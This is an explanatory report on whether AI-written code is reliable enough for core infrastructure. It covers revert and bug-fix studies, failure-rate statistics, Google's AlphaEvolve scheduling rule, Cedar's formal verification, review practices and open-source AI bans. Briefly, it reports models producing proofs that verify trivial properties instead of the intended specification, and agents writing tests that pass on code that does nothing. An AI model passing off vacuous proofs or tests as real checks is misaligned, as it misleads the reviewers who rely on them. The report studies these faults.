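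If AI-written changes had needed reverting twice as often as human-written ones, the share of changes reverted should have nearly doubled (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9). The automated reviewers the company introduced in the same period may have hidden some deterioration, but a large rise in the failures that lead to reverts looks unlikely. He and colleagues caution that counting reverts can miss incidents.

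In the same study, AI-labelled pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts. This means that engineers seldom used AI, or seldom applied the label, when undoing a change. It does not show that AI-written changes needed undoing less often.

The evidence from open-source projects is less favourable to AI. Xia and Miller (*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, 2026) tracked code line by line in 182 projects over 13 months. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by people. After they accounted for differences between projects and file types, agents' lines received corrective changes at a 49% higher rate (95% interval: 5% to 112%). *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) also reports that follow-up fixes were slightly more likely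 after changes involving AI.

This is compatible with the results from the two companies. Xia and Miller found no statistically significant difference in reverts, and most of the extra corrections were ordinary bug fixes. Neither company study measured bug fixes as directly. Code review may also explain some of the difference. In projects that merged more changes without review, agents' lines needed more later changes relative to people's lines.

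AI did clearly better than people on one measure, potential breaking changes, which could stop other programs that rely on the altered code from working. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) reports them in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's. Such breaks would be especially serious in foundational infrastructure. But people may do more of the work that requires breaking changes, such as removing an outdated feature, and many potential breaks never cause an incident.

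### Hidden AI code and unequal tasks

Few researchers have records like Google's, so most have to infer who wrote a change. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that developers mix AI-generated code with their own and do not always say so. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 changes involving Claude Code by searching for both its account name and the signatures it leaves in descriptions of changes. Searching for the account name alone, as most studies of adoption do, would have found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

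When researchers fail to identify AI-written changes, they count them as human-written, which makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose AI-written changes fail 2% of the time and human-written ones 1%. If half of the changes labeled human were written by AI, that group appears to fail 1.5% of the time, and the measured ratio falls from 2 to 1.33. Unidentified AI code therefore cannot explain why Xia and Miller found more bug fixes in agents' code, and the true gap may be larger than they measured.

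The two groups may also contain different kinds of work. The *Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement* study found that changes involving AI were less common in the 30 days before a release, which suggests that developers avoid AI when stability matters most. At Google, AI-written changes contained a higher proportion of new code. If adding new code is safer than editing code that people already depend on, the ratio of 0.9 makes AI look better than it is.

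A company could avoid this problem by taking similar tasks and randomly choosing which ones engineers do with AI. All the changes would go through the same checks, and someone who did not know whether AI was used for a change would decide whether it had caused an incident.

None of the main sources has all four parts of a good comparison:

| Source | Incidents | Number of changes | Rule for "AI-written" | Comparable human changes |
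|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo's survey | Yes, as leaders recall them | No | Leaders' judgement | No |
| Lightrun's survey | No, debugging in production | No | Leaders' judgement | No |
| CodeRabbit | No, issues in proposed changes | 470 | Hard to verify | Partly, 150 human pull requests |
| DORA's surveys | Respondents' estimates | Respondents' estimates | None, only how much people use AI | Partly, organisations that use AI less |
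| Faros AI | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| Tran and colleagues | No, reverts | 3.52 million, fewer for C++ | Strong, recorded during writing | Mostly, same company but smaller changes with less new code |
| He and colleagues | No, reverts | 196,212 | The company's own label | Partly, same company before it used much AI |
| Xia and Miller | No, corrective changes | Yes, counted by line | Agents' signatures, which miss hidden AI | Mostly, same projects and types of file |
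| *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* | No, potential breaking changes | 60,324 patches | Pull requests from known agents | Partly, the tasks may differ |

The Google study deserves the most weight because it is large and has records of authorship. It suggests that AI-written code does not cause more serious failures than human-written code once it has passed strong checks. None of these studies reports results for foundational infrastructure separately, so its rate could differ.

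### Twice the changes at a slightly higher failure rate

Small differences in the failure rate can matter less than the number of changes. Suppose a company releases 1,000 changes a month and 1% of them cause an incident, so it has ten incidents a month. If AI doubles the number of changes and raises the failure rate to 1.2%, the company will have 24. Ten of the 14 extra incidents would have happened at the old failure rate, and the higher rate adds the other four.

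It is realistic for a company's code changes to double. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the growth led Spotify to review its reliability controls, including testing and rollback capacity. If the company in the example doubled its changes, it would have 18 incidents a month instead of ten, even if AI lowered the failure rate to 0.9%. To stay at ten, it would have to halve the rate.

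He et al. observed a similar pattern. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI, and 1.4 times as many reverts. Reverts therefore fell as a share of pull requests but rose in number.

More incidents may be acceptable in exchange for twice as many new features, but users of a database or a network mostly want it to keep working. The extra changes could also prevent incidents if they repair hidden faults. An operator worried about the total number of incidents could limit how many changes reach core systems, whether people or AI wrote them. This would address the larger part of the increase without banning AI-written code. The operator should also weight each incident by the number of users affected and the minutes it lasted, since a brief fault in one service and a day-long email outage each add one to a simple count.

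Detecting the change from 1% to 1.2% takes a lot of data. The standard formula for the number of changes needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 1% and 1.2%, n is about 43,000 changes in each group, or 86,000 in total. A company that releases 2,000 changes a month, half of them AI-written, would need more than three and a half years to reach that total.

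The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month. At that pace, it would need about a year to collect enough for the comparison if AI and humans each wrote half. If AI wrote 90% of the changes, human-written ones would accumulate more slowly, and the total needed would rise to about 220,000 pull requests, which would take more than two and a half years. The comparison gets harder as AI writes more of the code, so companies that want to make it should start early.

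### Proving that failures are rare

An operator might instead want to know whether a particular agent is safe enough, for example whether fewer than one in 10,000 of its actions cause a failure. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, this drops below 5% at about 30,000 trials. So after 30,000 independent trials without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. If one trial fails, the operator needs about 47,000 trials in total for the same confidence.

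A useful shortcut is that n trials without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n.

An agent that takes 100 actions a day would need 300 days to complete 30,000 trials. By then the operator may have switched to a newer model, which would restart the count. Benchmarks are faster. An average Incident-Arena trial with GPT-6 Astra cost $3.28, so 30,000 trials would cost about $98,000, which a cloud provider could easily afford.

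But Incident-Arena has only 20 tasks, so each would run 1,500 times. The results would show very precisely how the agent handles those 20 faults, but would give very little information about how it handles new ones. Long experience in production has the same weakness. The defect behind the Exchange Online outage caused no known trouble for more than three months.

Rare failures also make the checks themselves hard to test. Jarmak describes an automatic grader tested on a typical sample of 100 items, only two of which are defective. If the grader misses one of the two, its measured detection rate drops by 50 percentage points. Jarmak proposes testing it instead on 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items, then reweighting the results to match how often each kind occurs.

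Nobody asks a new engineer to make 30,000 trial changes without a failure, and the evidence does not show that people fail less than once in 10,000 changes. Requiring this of an agent holds it to a higher standard than people. There is a reasonable argument for doing so, because an agent can act far more often than an engineer, and many copies of the same model may share a weakness. Such a weakness can affect every company that uses the model, while an engineer's mistaken habit affects the systems that engineer works on.

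## How AI-written code is checked before it runs in core systems

Few operators can wait for 30,000 failure-free trials before releasing a change, so they check the code itself. People read it, test it, sometimes prove mathematically that it has certain properties, and release it gradually. Each of these checks misses some kinds of fault.

### A scheduling rule for Borg

Borg, Google's cluster manager, chooses a machine for each job. Bad choices strand resources, because a machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job even if most of its processors are idle. By May 2025, Borg had been ranking machines for more than a year with a short rule written by AlphaEvolve, an AI system. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

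A longer white paper, also called *AlphaEvolve*, explains how the system works. The system starts from an existing program, here the rule Borg already used. Language models propose changes, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and a database keeps promising versions as starting points for further changes.

The rule needs only two numbers for each machine. Let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. Then:

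score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score, though it also weighs other objectives. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and to more when they differ. Machines therefore score best if they have plenty of room and the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory:

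| Machine | Free before the job | c and m | Score | Free after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 and 0.5 | −3.0 | 2 cores, 8 GB |
| B | 20 cores, 10 GB | 0.1 and 0.8 | −9.0 | 18 cores, 2 GB |

On this score Borg would pick A. Choosing B would leave 18 cores with hardly any memory to go with them.

During AlphaEvolve's search, Google scored each candidate rule in a simulator that used past records of its workloads and machines. Google then tested the winning rule on recent records that AlphaEvolve had not seen, in case the rule suited only the old ones. The rule beat the existing one, so Google deployed it to all its machines, where measurements agreed with the simulator's results.

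The rule can also do little harm, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad rule would waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it. The case is therefore good evidence that AI-written code can be useful in a core system, but weaker evidence that such code is reliable in general, because Google chose a problem where mistakes do limited damage and the 0.7% measures efficiency, not failures.

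Google preferred the rule to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network would have learned by trial and error to choose machines itself. The rule performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer can check a formula this short by hand, but not the millions of numbers in a neural network. A reviewer can quickly see, for example, that the formula as printed would divide by zero for a job that needed memory but no processor capacity, and can make sure that Borg never passes it such a job.

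Google's researchers are still working on schedulers that use learned models. In *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, Worah and Maas (2025) describe a scheduler that repeatedly updates its prediction of how long each running virtual machine will last. Operators of such a system have to keep checking its predictions as well as its code.

The code ban would have kept AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule out of Borg, but the action ban and the approval rule would not have, because AlphaEvolve had finished its work before the scheduling rule went live.

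### More freedom, more checking

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure. AlphaEvolve has improved the rules by which Spanner, one of Google's main databases, reorganises its stored data. This cut write amplification (the amount of data written to storage relative to what users asked to save) by 20%. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for what to keep in fast temporary storage in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. Both figures measure efficiency.

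The AlphaEvolve white paper shows that Google's checks depended on what the system could change. In one project, AlphaEvolve set how a large matrix multiplication was divided into smaller pieces but could not alter the underlying mathematics, so Google mainly had to measure speed. In another, it rewrote low-level instructions for part of a language model, where a mistake could have produced wrong answers. Google compared every version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

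All this depends on someone choosing a good score. In *Self-Defining Systems*, Anderson, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) point out that people still have to give AlphaEvolve the boundaries of the component and a way to evaluate it. Google Cloud likewise tells AlphaEvolve customers to start by writing a scoring function. If a database team scored only the amount of data written, the search could favour a rule that made reading slower.

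### What Amazon proves about Cedar, and what it only tests

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for writing rules about who may do what. Before a sensitive operation, an application queries Cedar's authorization engine. The engine allows the request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. A fault in the engine could expose private data or lock out legitimate users.

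Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, do not report using AI to write the engine, but their method would work whoever wrote the code:

1. The engineers wrote a short, simple model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.
2. They proved seven properties of the model. For example, a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy, the order of the policies never affects the decision, and every function eventually finishes.
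3. They wrote the production engine separately in Rust, a mainstream programming language.
4. Every day, a program generates random policies and requests, usually millions of them, and gives the same ones to the model and the production engine. If the answers differ, at least one of the two has a bug.

The proofs therefore cover the 1,673-line model, not the 15,693 lines of Rust that applications use. The engineers rely on testing alone to check that the Rust code matches the model. Some of the Rust code, such as the parser that reads policy text, has no model. The engineers test this code directly, for instance by writing a policy out as text and checking that the parser reads back the same policy. They considered proving the Rust code correct, but judged in 2024 that the available tools could not handle it.

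The engineers found four bugs while writing proofs and 21 through random testing. One of the four made Cedar's validator, which checks policies for mistakes, run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed this bug because it was extremely unlikely to generate such an input. But no proof about the model could have revealed that the Rust code accepted a form of network address that the model rejected. In another case, the model wrongly rejected a valid address.

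Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed. Two involved malformed policies, which the policy generators never produced. The parser crashed on some of these policies and wrongly accepted others. Another bug was in the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group. Random testing depends on the quality of its inputs. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were simply "true" or "false", which tests very little.

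AWS has since extended the method to a tool that analyses the policies themselves, for example to check whether a set of policies would deny every request. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports 505 hours of work on the proofs and 158 on the models. The proofs assume that the solver, a separate program that does the logical reasoning, is correct. As with the engine, AWS runs a Rust version in production and compares it with the Lean version daily.

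AWS now uses a language model to turn plain-English instructions into Cedar policies. Software first checks that each policy refers to real tools and settings. A mathematical analysis then checks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. These checks catch gross errors, but a policy that allowed refunds of up to $5,000 when its author meant $500 would pass both.

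### How well AI writes verified code

A verified program consists of a specification of what it should do, the code, and a proof that the code meets the specification. AI does far better when people supply the specification and the code, and it only has to write the proof.

The DafnyBench benchmark gives a model a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and the model must restore missing hints that the checker needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model solved about 89% of these tasks, and that about 96% were each solved by at least one model. *VeriContest* (2026) uses a much harder test, in which the model must write all three parts for programming competition problems, and every model scored below 7%.

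The newest results are only slightly better. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) built a system of seven cooperating agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7. It succeeded in 7.8% of its attempts at one part of VeriContest, compared with 1.9% when the same model had a single try at each problem. The agents could also repair their mistakes, so the comparison does not show how much dividing the work between them helped. Opus 4.7 has had several successors, which may do considerably better.

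Competition problems are also much smaller than infrastructure software. *P³* (2026) comes closer to it by taking tasks from real software libraries. *AutoSpec* (2026) translates real Rust programs into Lean mechanically, because a language model might subtly change what a program does. Mechanical translation could eventually narrow the gap that Cedar's engineers cover with random tests. *AutoSpec* builds on Aeneas, one of the tools those engineers considered not yet ready in 2024.

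### A correct proof of the wrong property

A high rate of "verified" programs can mean very little if the proofs don't cover what the programs are supposed to do. Vempaty and colleagues followed another team's published method to have Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for short programming tasks. The proof checker accepted 99.1% of them, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof that referred to a separate specification, and 94.7% contained no statement of what the result should be. The checker had confirmed basic points, such as that the program finishes. Many of these programs may well have done what the user wanted, but their proofs didn't show it.

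Even a program with a specification can have a correct proof of the wrong property. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 meets it, and the checker is right to accept the proof. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program still returns 0. Stronger specifications can leave gaps too:

| Specification | A wrong program that meets it |
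|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | Always return 0 |
| The result is in the list | Return the first number |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | Return the largest number plus one |
| The result is in the list and at least as large as every number in it | None, if the list is not empty |

A proof could have missed the fault in the automation behind AWS's October 2025 outage. An engineer could have proved that each Enactor checks that a plan is newer before starting to apply it, which was true throughout the outage. The engineer also needed to check whether a clean-up could ever delete the plan in use.

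Testing a specification on answers known to be wrong can show that it is too weak. For example, a specification for finding the largest number is too weak if it accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7. This method finds only the gaps that somebody thinks to test. When Vempaty and colleagues required every proof to refer to a separate specification, 11.5% of the verified programs in one set of problems and 14.8% in another still failed hidden tests. Incomplete specifications are a likely reason, though the failures do not prove it.

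Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, recommends validating the specification before generating the code and the proof. Checking the specification is also a good use of reviewers' time if it is much shorter than the code, as Cedar's model is. But a real system has to balance reliability, security, cost, speed and energy use, and Anderson and colleagues leave open how to specify that balance precisely enough for an agent.

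### How often people review AI-written code

Most AI-written code has no proof of correctness, so its reliability depends heavily on human review. Estimates of how often people review it vary, mainly because researchers count different things.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in open-source projects. They found no recorded review for 61%, and a person took part in reviewing about 16%. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, the rates of human review were nearly the same, at about 30% for the agents' pull requests and 31% for the people's.

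About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues also counted brief remarks such as "done" or "thanks" as human review, so their figures for human review overstate how often anyone examined the code carefully.

Changes that projects accept get more human review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that over half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that had fallen close to the share for people's pull requests, about 14%.

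The developer who had asked the agent for the change was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests; the equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues note that agents' work appears to get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if not. For infrastructure, it is more useful not to count the developer, who can easily see that the agent changed the wrong thing but is less likely to notice a mistake in the original request.

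Surveys suggest that many companies also skip full review. In Sonar's 2026 survey of more than 1,100 developers, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded history). New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* found that 62% of technology leaders say their teams release AI-generated code without checking every line by hand, though those teams may still test it thoroughly. Both companies sell tools that help with such code.

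Reviewing AI-written code also takes more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In Sonar's survey, 38% of developers said AI-generated code took more effort to review than a colleague's code.

None of these figures covers foundational infrastructure separately. Large cloud providers may do better, since AWS requires a team member to approve every change to a service.

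### Which faults each check misses

A staged rollout can catch faults that nobody anticipated, because it exposes the change to real users, but it works best for common faults. Suppose a fault affects one request in 100,000, and the first stage handles 10,000 requests. The chance of at least one failure at that stage is about 10% (1 − 0.99999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰). A later stage with a million requests would have about ten failures, but an alarm set to go off when 0.1% of requests fail would need a thousand. The fault could therefore reach every region without stopping the rollout.

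A rollback restores the old program, but not necessarily the data. If a new version of a billing system saves wrong amounts for two days, the wrong amounts remain after the rollback, and engineers have to correct them or restore the earlier data from a backup.

| Check | What it catches well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Changes that are unnecessary, dangerous or not what the user wanted | Subtle faults in large changes, and effects on code the reviewer does not see |
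| Independent tests | Wrong results in situations the testers thought of | Situations they did not think of |
| Random comparison with a model or an older version | Different answers to unusual inputs | Inputs the generator rarely or never produces, and mistakes both versions share |
| Simulation with past workloads | Poor performance under familiar conditions | Conditions absent from the records |
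| Formal verification | Any violation of the specification, however rare the input | Requirements missing from the specification, and faults in software outside the proof |
| Staged rollout | Frequent failures with real users | Rare or delayed failures, and wrong results that trigger no alarm |
| Rollback | Nothing, but it limits how long a known fault lasts | Damage to data, and harm already done |

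Several checks help most when they miss different faults. If one model writes the specification, the code and the tests and then reviews the result, a single misunderstanding can get past every check. Similarly, the agents rewriting Linux utilities wrote tests that missed the same problems they had overlooked in the code. Google's evidence for the Borg rule came from records of real workloads and measurements on live machines, rather than from the model that wrote the rule.

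## Projects and authorities that restrict AI

Some open-source projects avoid the work of checking AI-written code by refusing to accept it. The operating systems Gentoo and NetBSD and the virtual-machine program QEMU had such bans in late 2026, while the Linux kernel and the compiler project LLVM accepted AI-written code if a person took responsibility for it. All three projects with bans give copyright as a reason, and only Gentoo also gives code quality.

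### What the three bans cover

Gentoo is a Linux distribution, a complete operating system built around the Linux kernel. In April 2024 its council forbade any contribution made with the help of AI tools that process natural language. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) lists three kinds of concern:

- **Copyright:** The law on generated content is unsettled, so using it could infringe someone's copyright or weaken Gentoo's own claims.
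- **Quality:** Models are good at producing content that looks plausible but means nothing. This could make Gentoo worse, and finding the mistakes takes an unfair amount of other people's effort.
- **Ethics:** AI companies train models on copyrighted work and use a lot of energy and water. The council also objects to harm to employees, worse customer service, and spam.

The council is willing to reconsider for a tool that raises none of these concerns, so proof that a model writes reliable code would not be enough.

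Gentoo's AI ban applies to its own projects but not to the outside software it packages, even if that software's developers use AI. A Gentoo computer therefore runs a Linux kernel that may contain AI-written code. Gloor (2026), in *Which Linux distros have banned AI code?*, lists seven Linux distributions with bans, including Gentoo, but warns that nobody can entirely escape AI on Linux. Someone who avoids AI-written code for fear of crashes would need a ban that covers the kernel too.

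NetBSD develops its own kernel, so its ban covers kernel code too. A developer added the rule in May 2024, according to NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024). It is part of an existing guideline on "tainted" code, meaning code that NetBSD may have no right to distribute, so it concerns licences rather than bugs. NetBSD presumes that code from a language model is tainted, and developers may add it only with written approval from the core group that leads the project.

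QEMU is probably the most important of the three to cloud platforms, because it runs virtual machines. Under its *Code provenance* policy, QEMU declines any contribution that it knows or suspects AI helped to write. Contributors may still use AI for research, debugging and finding faults, as long as their submissions don't include its output.

QEMU's reasons for banning AI-generated code are entirely legal. Every contributor has to sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit the code. Models learn from large amounts of code under restrictive licences, and the legal status of their output is unsettled, so QEMU doubts that anyone can honestly sign for it. The project always meant to revisit the ban. Berrangé, who proposed it in the June 2025 patch *docs*, advised the project to "start strict and safe, then relax".

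### The proposal to relax QEMU's ban

In May 2026 Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed to do that. Bonzini argued that a complete ban had become harder to justify as the tools improved, and that projects accepting AI-written code had not run into serious legal trouble. The proposal would allow AI to write four kinds of contribution:

- mechanical changes, such as moving a field from one data structure to another
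- bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests
- documentation and comments
- tests, if the contributor confirms that each one fails without the code it is meant to check

The last condition would have caught the weak tests in the Wisconsin study of Linux utilities, which passed even though the options they covered did nothing.

Bonzini's proposal for QEMU would keep AI out of core code unless a maintainer (a developer responsible for part of the project) agreed in advance. Bonzini wanted to allow AI only where QEMU could easily remove code that turned out to be copied, and core code is hard to remove because other code comes to depend on it. Bonzini's reasons were legal, but an engineer worried about crashes might propose the same restriction, since faults in core code also spread furthest.

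Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to letting individual maintainers make exceptions. Maydell argued that a maintainer can reasonably volunteer for more work if the policy is meant to spare maintainers effort, but that if it is meant to limit the damage from copied code, the whole project bears the risk and should follow the same rule. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge some code too specific to QEMU to be a copy of anything.

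Maydell was least keen on AI-written documentation. Code has to compile and pass tests, but only human readers check documentation. Comments should also record what the programmer intended. If a model writes them from the code, they describe what the code does, including its mistakes, and a later reader loses a way to notice where the code differs from the programmer's intent.

The ban was still in force on 12 October 2026, when the catalogue Open Source Says No last checked it.

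### Accepting AI-written code from a responsible person

The Linux kernel uses the same certificate as QEMU but, unlike QEMU, accepts AI-generated code. Under the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a person can sign the certificate. That person must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence and take full responsibility for it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rules to a 2025 meeting of maintainers, where the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus. The rules took effect with Linux 7.0.

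The two projects disagree about what a careful reviewer can detect. A reviewer can find a bug by reading and testing the code, but cannot tell from reading it that a model has reproduced 30 lines of someone else's program. Bonzini accepts that attentiveness and oversight are not a practical defence against copying. The kernel's rule makes somebody answerable for copied code, but that person has no reliable way to find it.

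Kernel contributors should also mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag that names the model. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", arguing that naming it gives software companies free advertising and adds little useful information. In the discussion of Brauner's patch, Jonathan Corbet noted that at least one maintainer already removed the tags before applying patches.

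The tags would be useful for measuring reliability, even if they don't help a reviewer. Researchers could use them to compare how often AI-assisted and other kernel changes need fixing and, if the tags name the model, to see whether newer models do better. Neither comparison will be reliable if maintainers remove the tags. Bonzini's proposal for QEMU would record whether AI helped with code, tests, documentation or research, but not which model was used.

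LLVM, a set of compiler components that many programming languages use, lets contributors use any tool as long as there is a "human in the loop". Contributors must read and review everything a model generates before asking anyone else to look at it, and be able to answer questions about it. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project had managed without a formal rule until AI brought a rise in "nuisance contributions" during 2025.

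Debian, another Linux distribution, held a vote on whether to allow AI-assisted contributions. In the debate beforehand, preserved in Debian's *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), Arian Ott argued for restricting AI because people use Debian for its stability, which AI-generated contributions would put at risk. Ott added that Debian might be running in nuclear power plants, and questioned whether maintainers should carry the burden if something went wrong. Ott was right to consider the harm a failure could do, but offered no evidence that AI-written changes fail more often.

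Debian's developers rejected an LLM ban in August 2026. The winning option encourages but doesn't require contributors to disclose their use of AI (Pogorelec, 2026, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*). Contributors must read, test and fix a model's output, and they remain responsible for its quality and licensing. They may not give confidential material, such as unpublished security flaws, to outside AI services without permission. They should discuss mass bug reports or large batches of patches with the project first.

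Pogorelec points out that Debian added no new check and relies on the human review it already had. Pogorelec also cites an OX Security analysis of more than 300 code repositories, which found that AI-written code was no worse per line, but that there was so much of it that teams cut back on reading and testing it. If the same happens at Debian, human review, its main protection, will weaken as contributors use AI more.

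### How far the rules rest on reliability

| Project | Rule in late 2026 | Main stated reasons | Place of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Bans AI-assisted contributions to its own projects | Copyright, quality, reviewers' effort, ethics | Direct, but one concern among several |
| NetBSD | Bans AI-generated code without written approval | Copyright | None stated |
| QEMU | Bans contributions with AI-generated content | Copyright | None stated |
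| Linux kernel | Accepts AI-assisted code that a person signs for | Licensing, accountability | Indirect, because the person must review the code |
| LLVM | Accepts AI-assisted code that the contributor has reviewed | Reviewers' time | Indirect, because the code must merit a review |
| Debian | Accepts AI-assisted work, with voluntary disclosure | AI can save volunteers time | Direct, because contributors must test and fix the output |

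Better evidence about failures would therefore do little to change the bans at NetBSD and QEMU. The Wisconsin researchers' favourable results for AI-written utilities, for example, don't establish whether a contributor has the right to submit the code to QEMU, though a court ruling might. For the same reason, the bans are not evidence that experienced engineers have measured AI-written code and found it unreliable.

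The Gentoo council made its claim about quality in April 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. Its point about reviewers' effort holds up better, because mistakes become harder to find as models write more convincing code.

Recent changes mostly loosen the rules. In November 2026 Libreboot, which makes software that starts a computer before its operating system loads, dropped its complete ban on AI-generated contributions. It now aims to reduce them but allows exceptions when necessary, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026).

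NetBSD has kept its ban and may be benefiting from it. Pixel Magazine's *NetBSD assume-se como o sistema open source sem IA* (2026) reports that the project received a record 120 donations in September 2026, worth $120,282 against a target of $50,000. The magazine credits demand for human-written software. This is plausible, but the magazine cites no survey of the donors, who could value such software for reasons other than reliability.

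Nobody can fully enforce these rules. Pogorelec notes that Debian's reviewers cannot tell from a patch whether a person or a model wrote it. QEMU's reviewers cannot tell either. A ban probably deters honest contributors more than careless ones, who are the most likely to submit code they have not read.

All of these rules also govern what goes into the software, not how people use it. A company could let an AI agent delete servers running NetBSD without breaking NetBSD's rule.

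### Government advice on physical plant

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It addresses how operators use AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical plant such as power stations and waterworks, where failures can injure people. CISA's partners include the FBI and the national cybersecurity centres of the United Kingdom, Canada and the Netherlands.

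The agencies acknowledge that engineers in critical infrastructure have used machine learning and statistical models for many years. Their guidance focuses on machine learning, large language models and AI agents because combining these with operational technology raises more complex safety and security problems. CISA says operators can also apply the guidance to older automation that follows fixed logic.

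In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, Marcus Fowler, who runs the security vendor Darktrace Federal, says the agencies urge caution about using approaches that put a language model first for safety decisions. He says their unpredictability and limited explainability create unacceptable risk where human safety is at stake. SC Media adds that the agencies want operators to train staff to interpret AI output properly and not to rely on AI too much.

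Both reasons concern reliability, but neither is about how often AI fails. An operator can plan for a pump that fails once in 10,000 hours by installing a second one. Planning for a controller is much harder when nobody can describe its failures in advance, even if they are rarer. Physical plant also lacks some of the protection cloud systems have, since a rollback can restore a program's settings but cannot return water that has gone over a dam.

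This advice is closest to the action ban, though it covers fewer actions. It is not a code ban, and a language model could still summarise alarms for the person who makes the decision.

New Zealand's NCSC (2025), one of the agencies, says the principles provide "practical information" for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. They are advisory, although a regulator or a customer's contract could require an operator to follow them. They cover operational technology, such as a data centre's cooling and power controls, but not most of the systems behind recent cloud outages, such as the programs that manage DynamoDB's DNS records.

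### Why maintainers hesitate

Engineers who maintain infrastructure software complain more about contributors who don't understand their AI-written code than about bugs in it. At NLnet Labs, which develops Unbound, a program that looks up names in the DNS, a colleague reviews each developer's new features line by line, partly so that someone else can maintain them. Band (2026) writes in *Maintaining the love for coding in the time of AI* that anyone can now ask an agent to add support for an internet standard to NLnet Labs' software and soon have 4,000 lines of plausible code that may even partly work.

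Band compares such a contribution to a free puppy, because NLnet Labs would have to look after it for years. NLnet Labs developers therefore ask contributors to explain their design choices, and the contributors almost never can. Code that works when it arrives can still reduce reliability if its contributor cannot explain it. When it later fails, the people repairing it will have to work out what it was meant to do, which lengthens the repair time in the availability formula.

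The developers of Rust, the language AWS uses for Cedar's production engine, have had similar trouble. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains why five of the project's teams adopted rules on AI for its main code repository in 2026. A polished, well-tested pull request used to show that its author had put in effort and understood the code. With AI, it no longer shows either, so reviewers have less to help them decide how closely to check it. For their first contribution, some newcomers chose changes to how the compiler optimises programs, where a mistake could introduce faults into other people's correct code.

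Rust had 1,281 open pull requests when Nelson wrote. The project had long had more people willing to write code than to review it, and a small increase in submissions can make such a queue grow without limit. As a hypothetical example, suppose reviewers can handle 100 pull requests a week and 100 arrive. If AI adds ten a week, the queue grows by 520 in a year, even if the added ones are as good as the rest. Nelson adds that much of a reviewer's work is deciding whether a change is a good idea, and better code does not make that decision easier.

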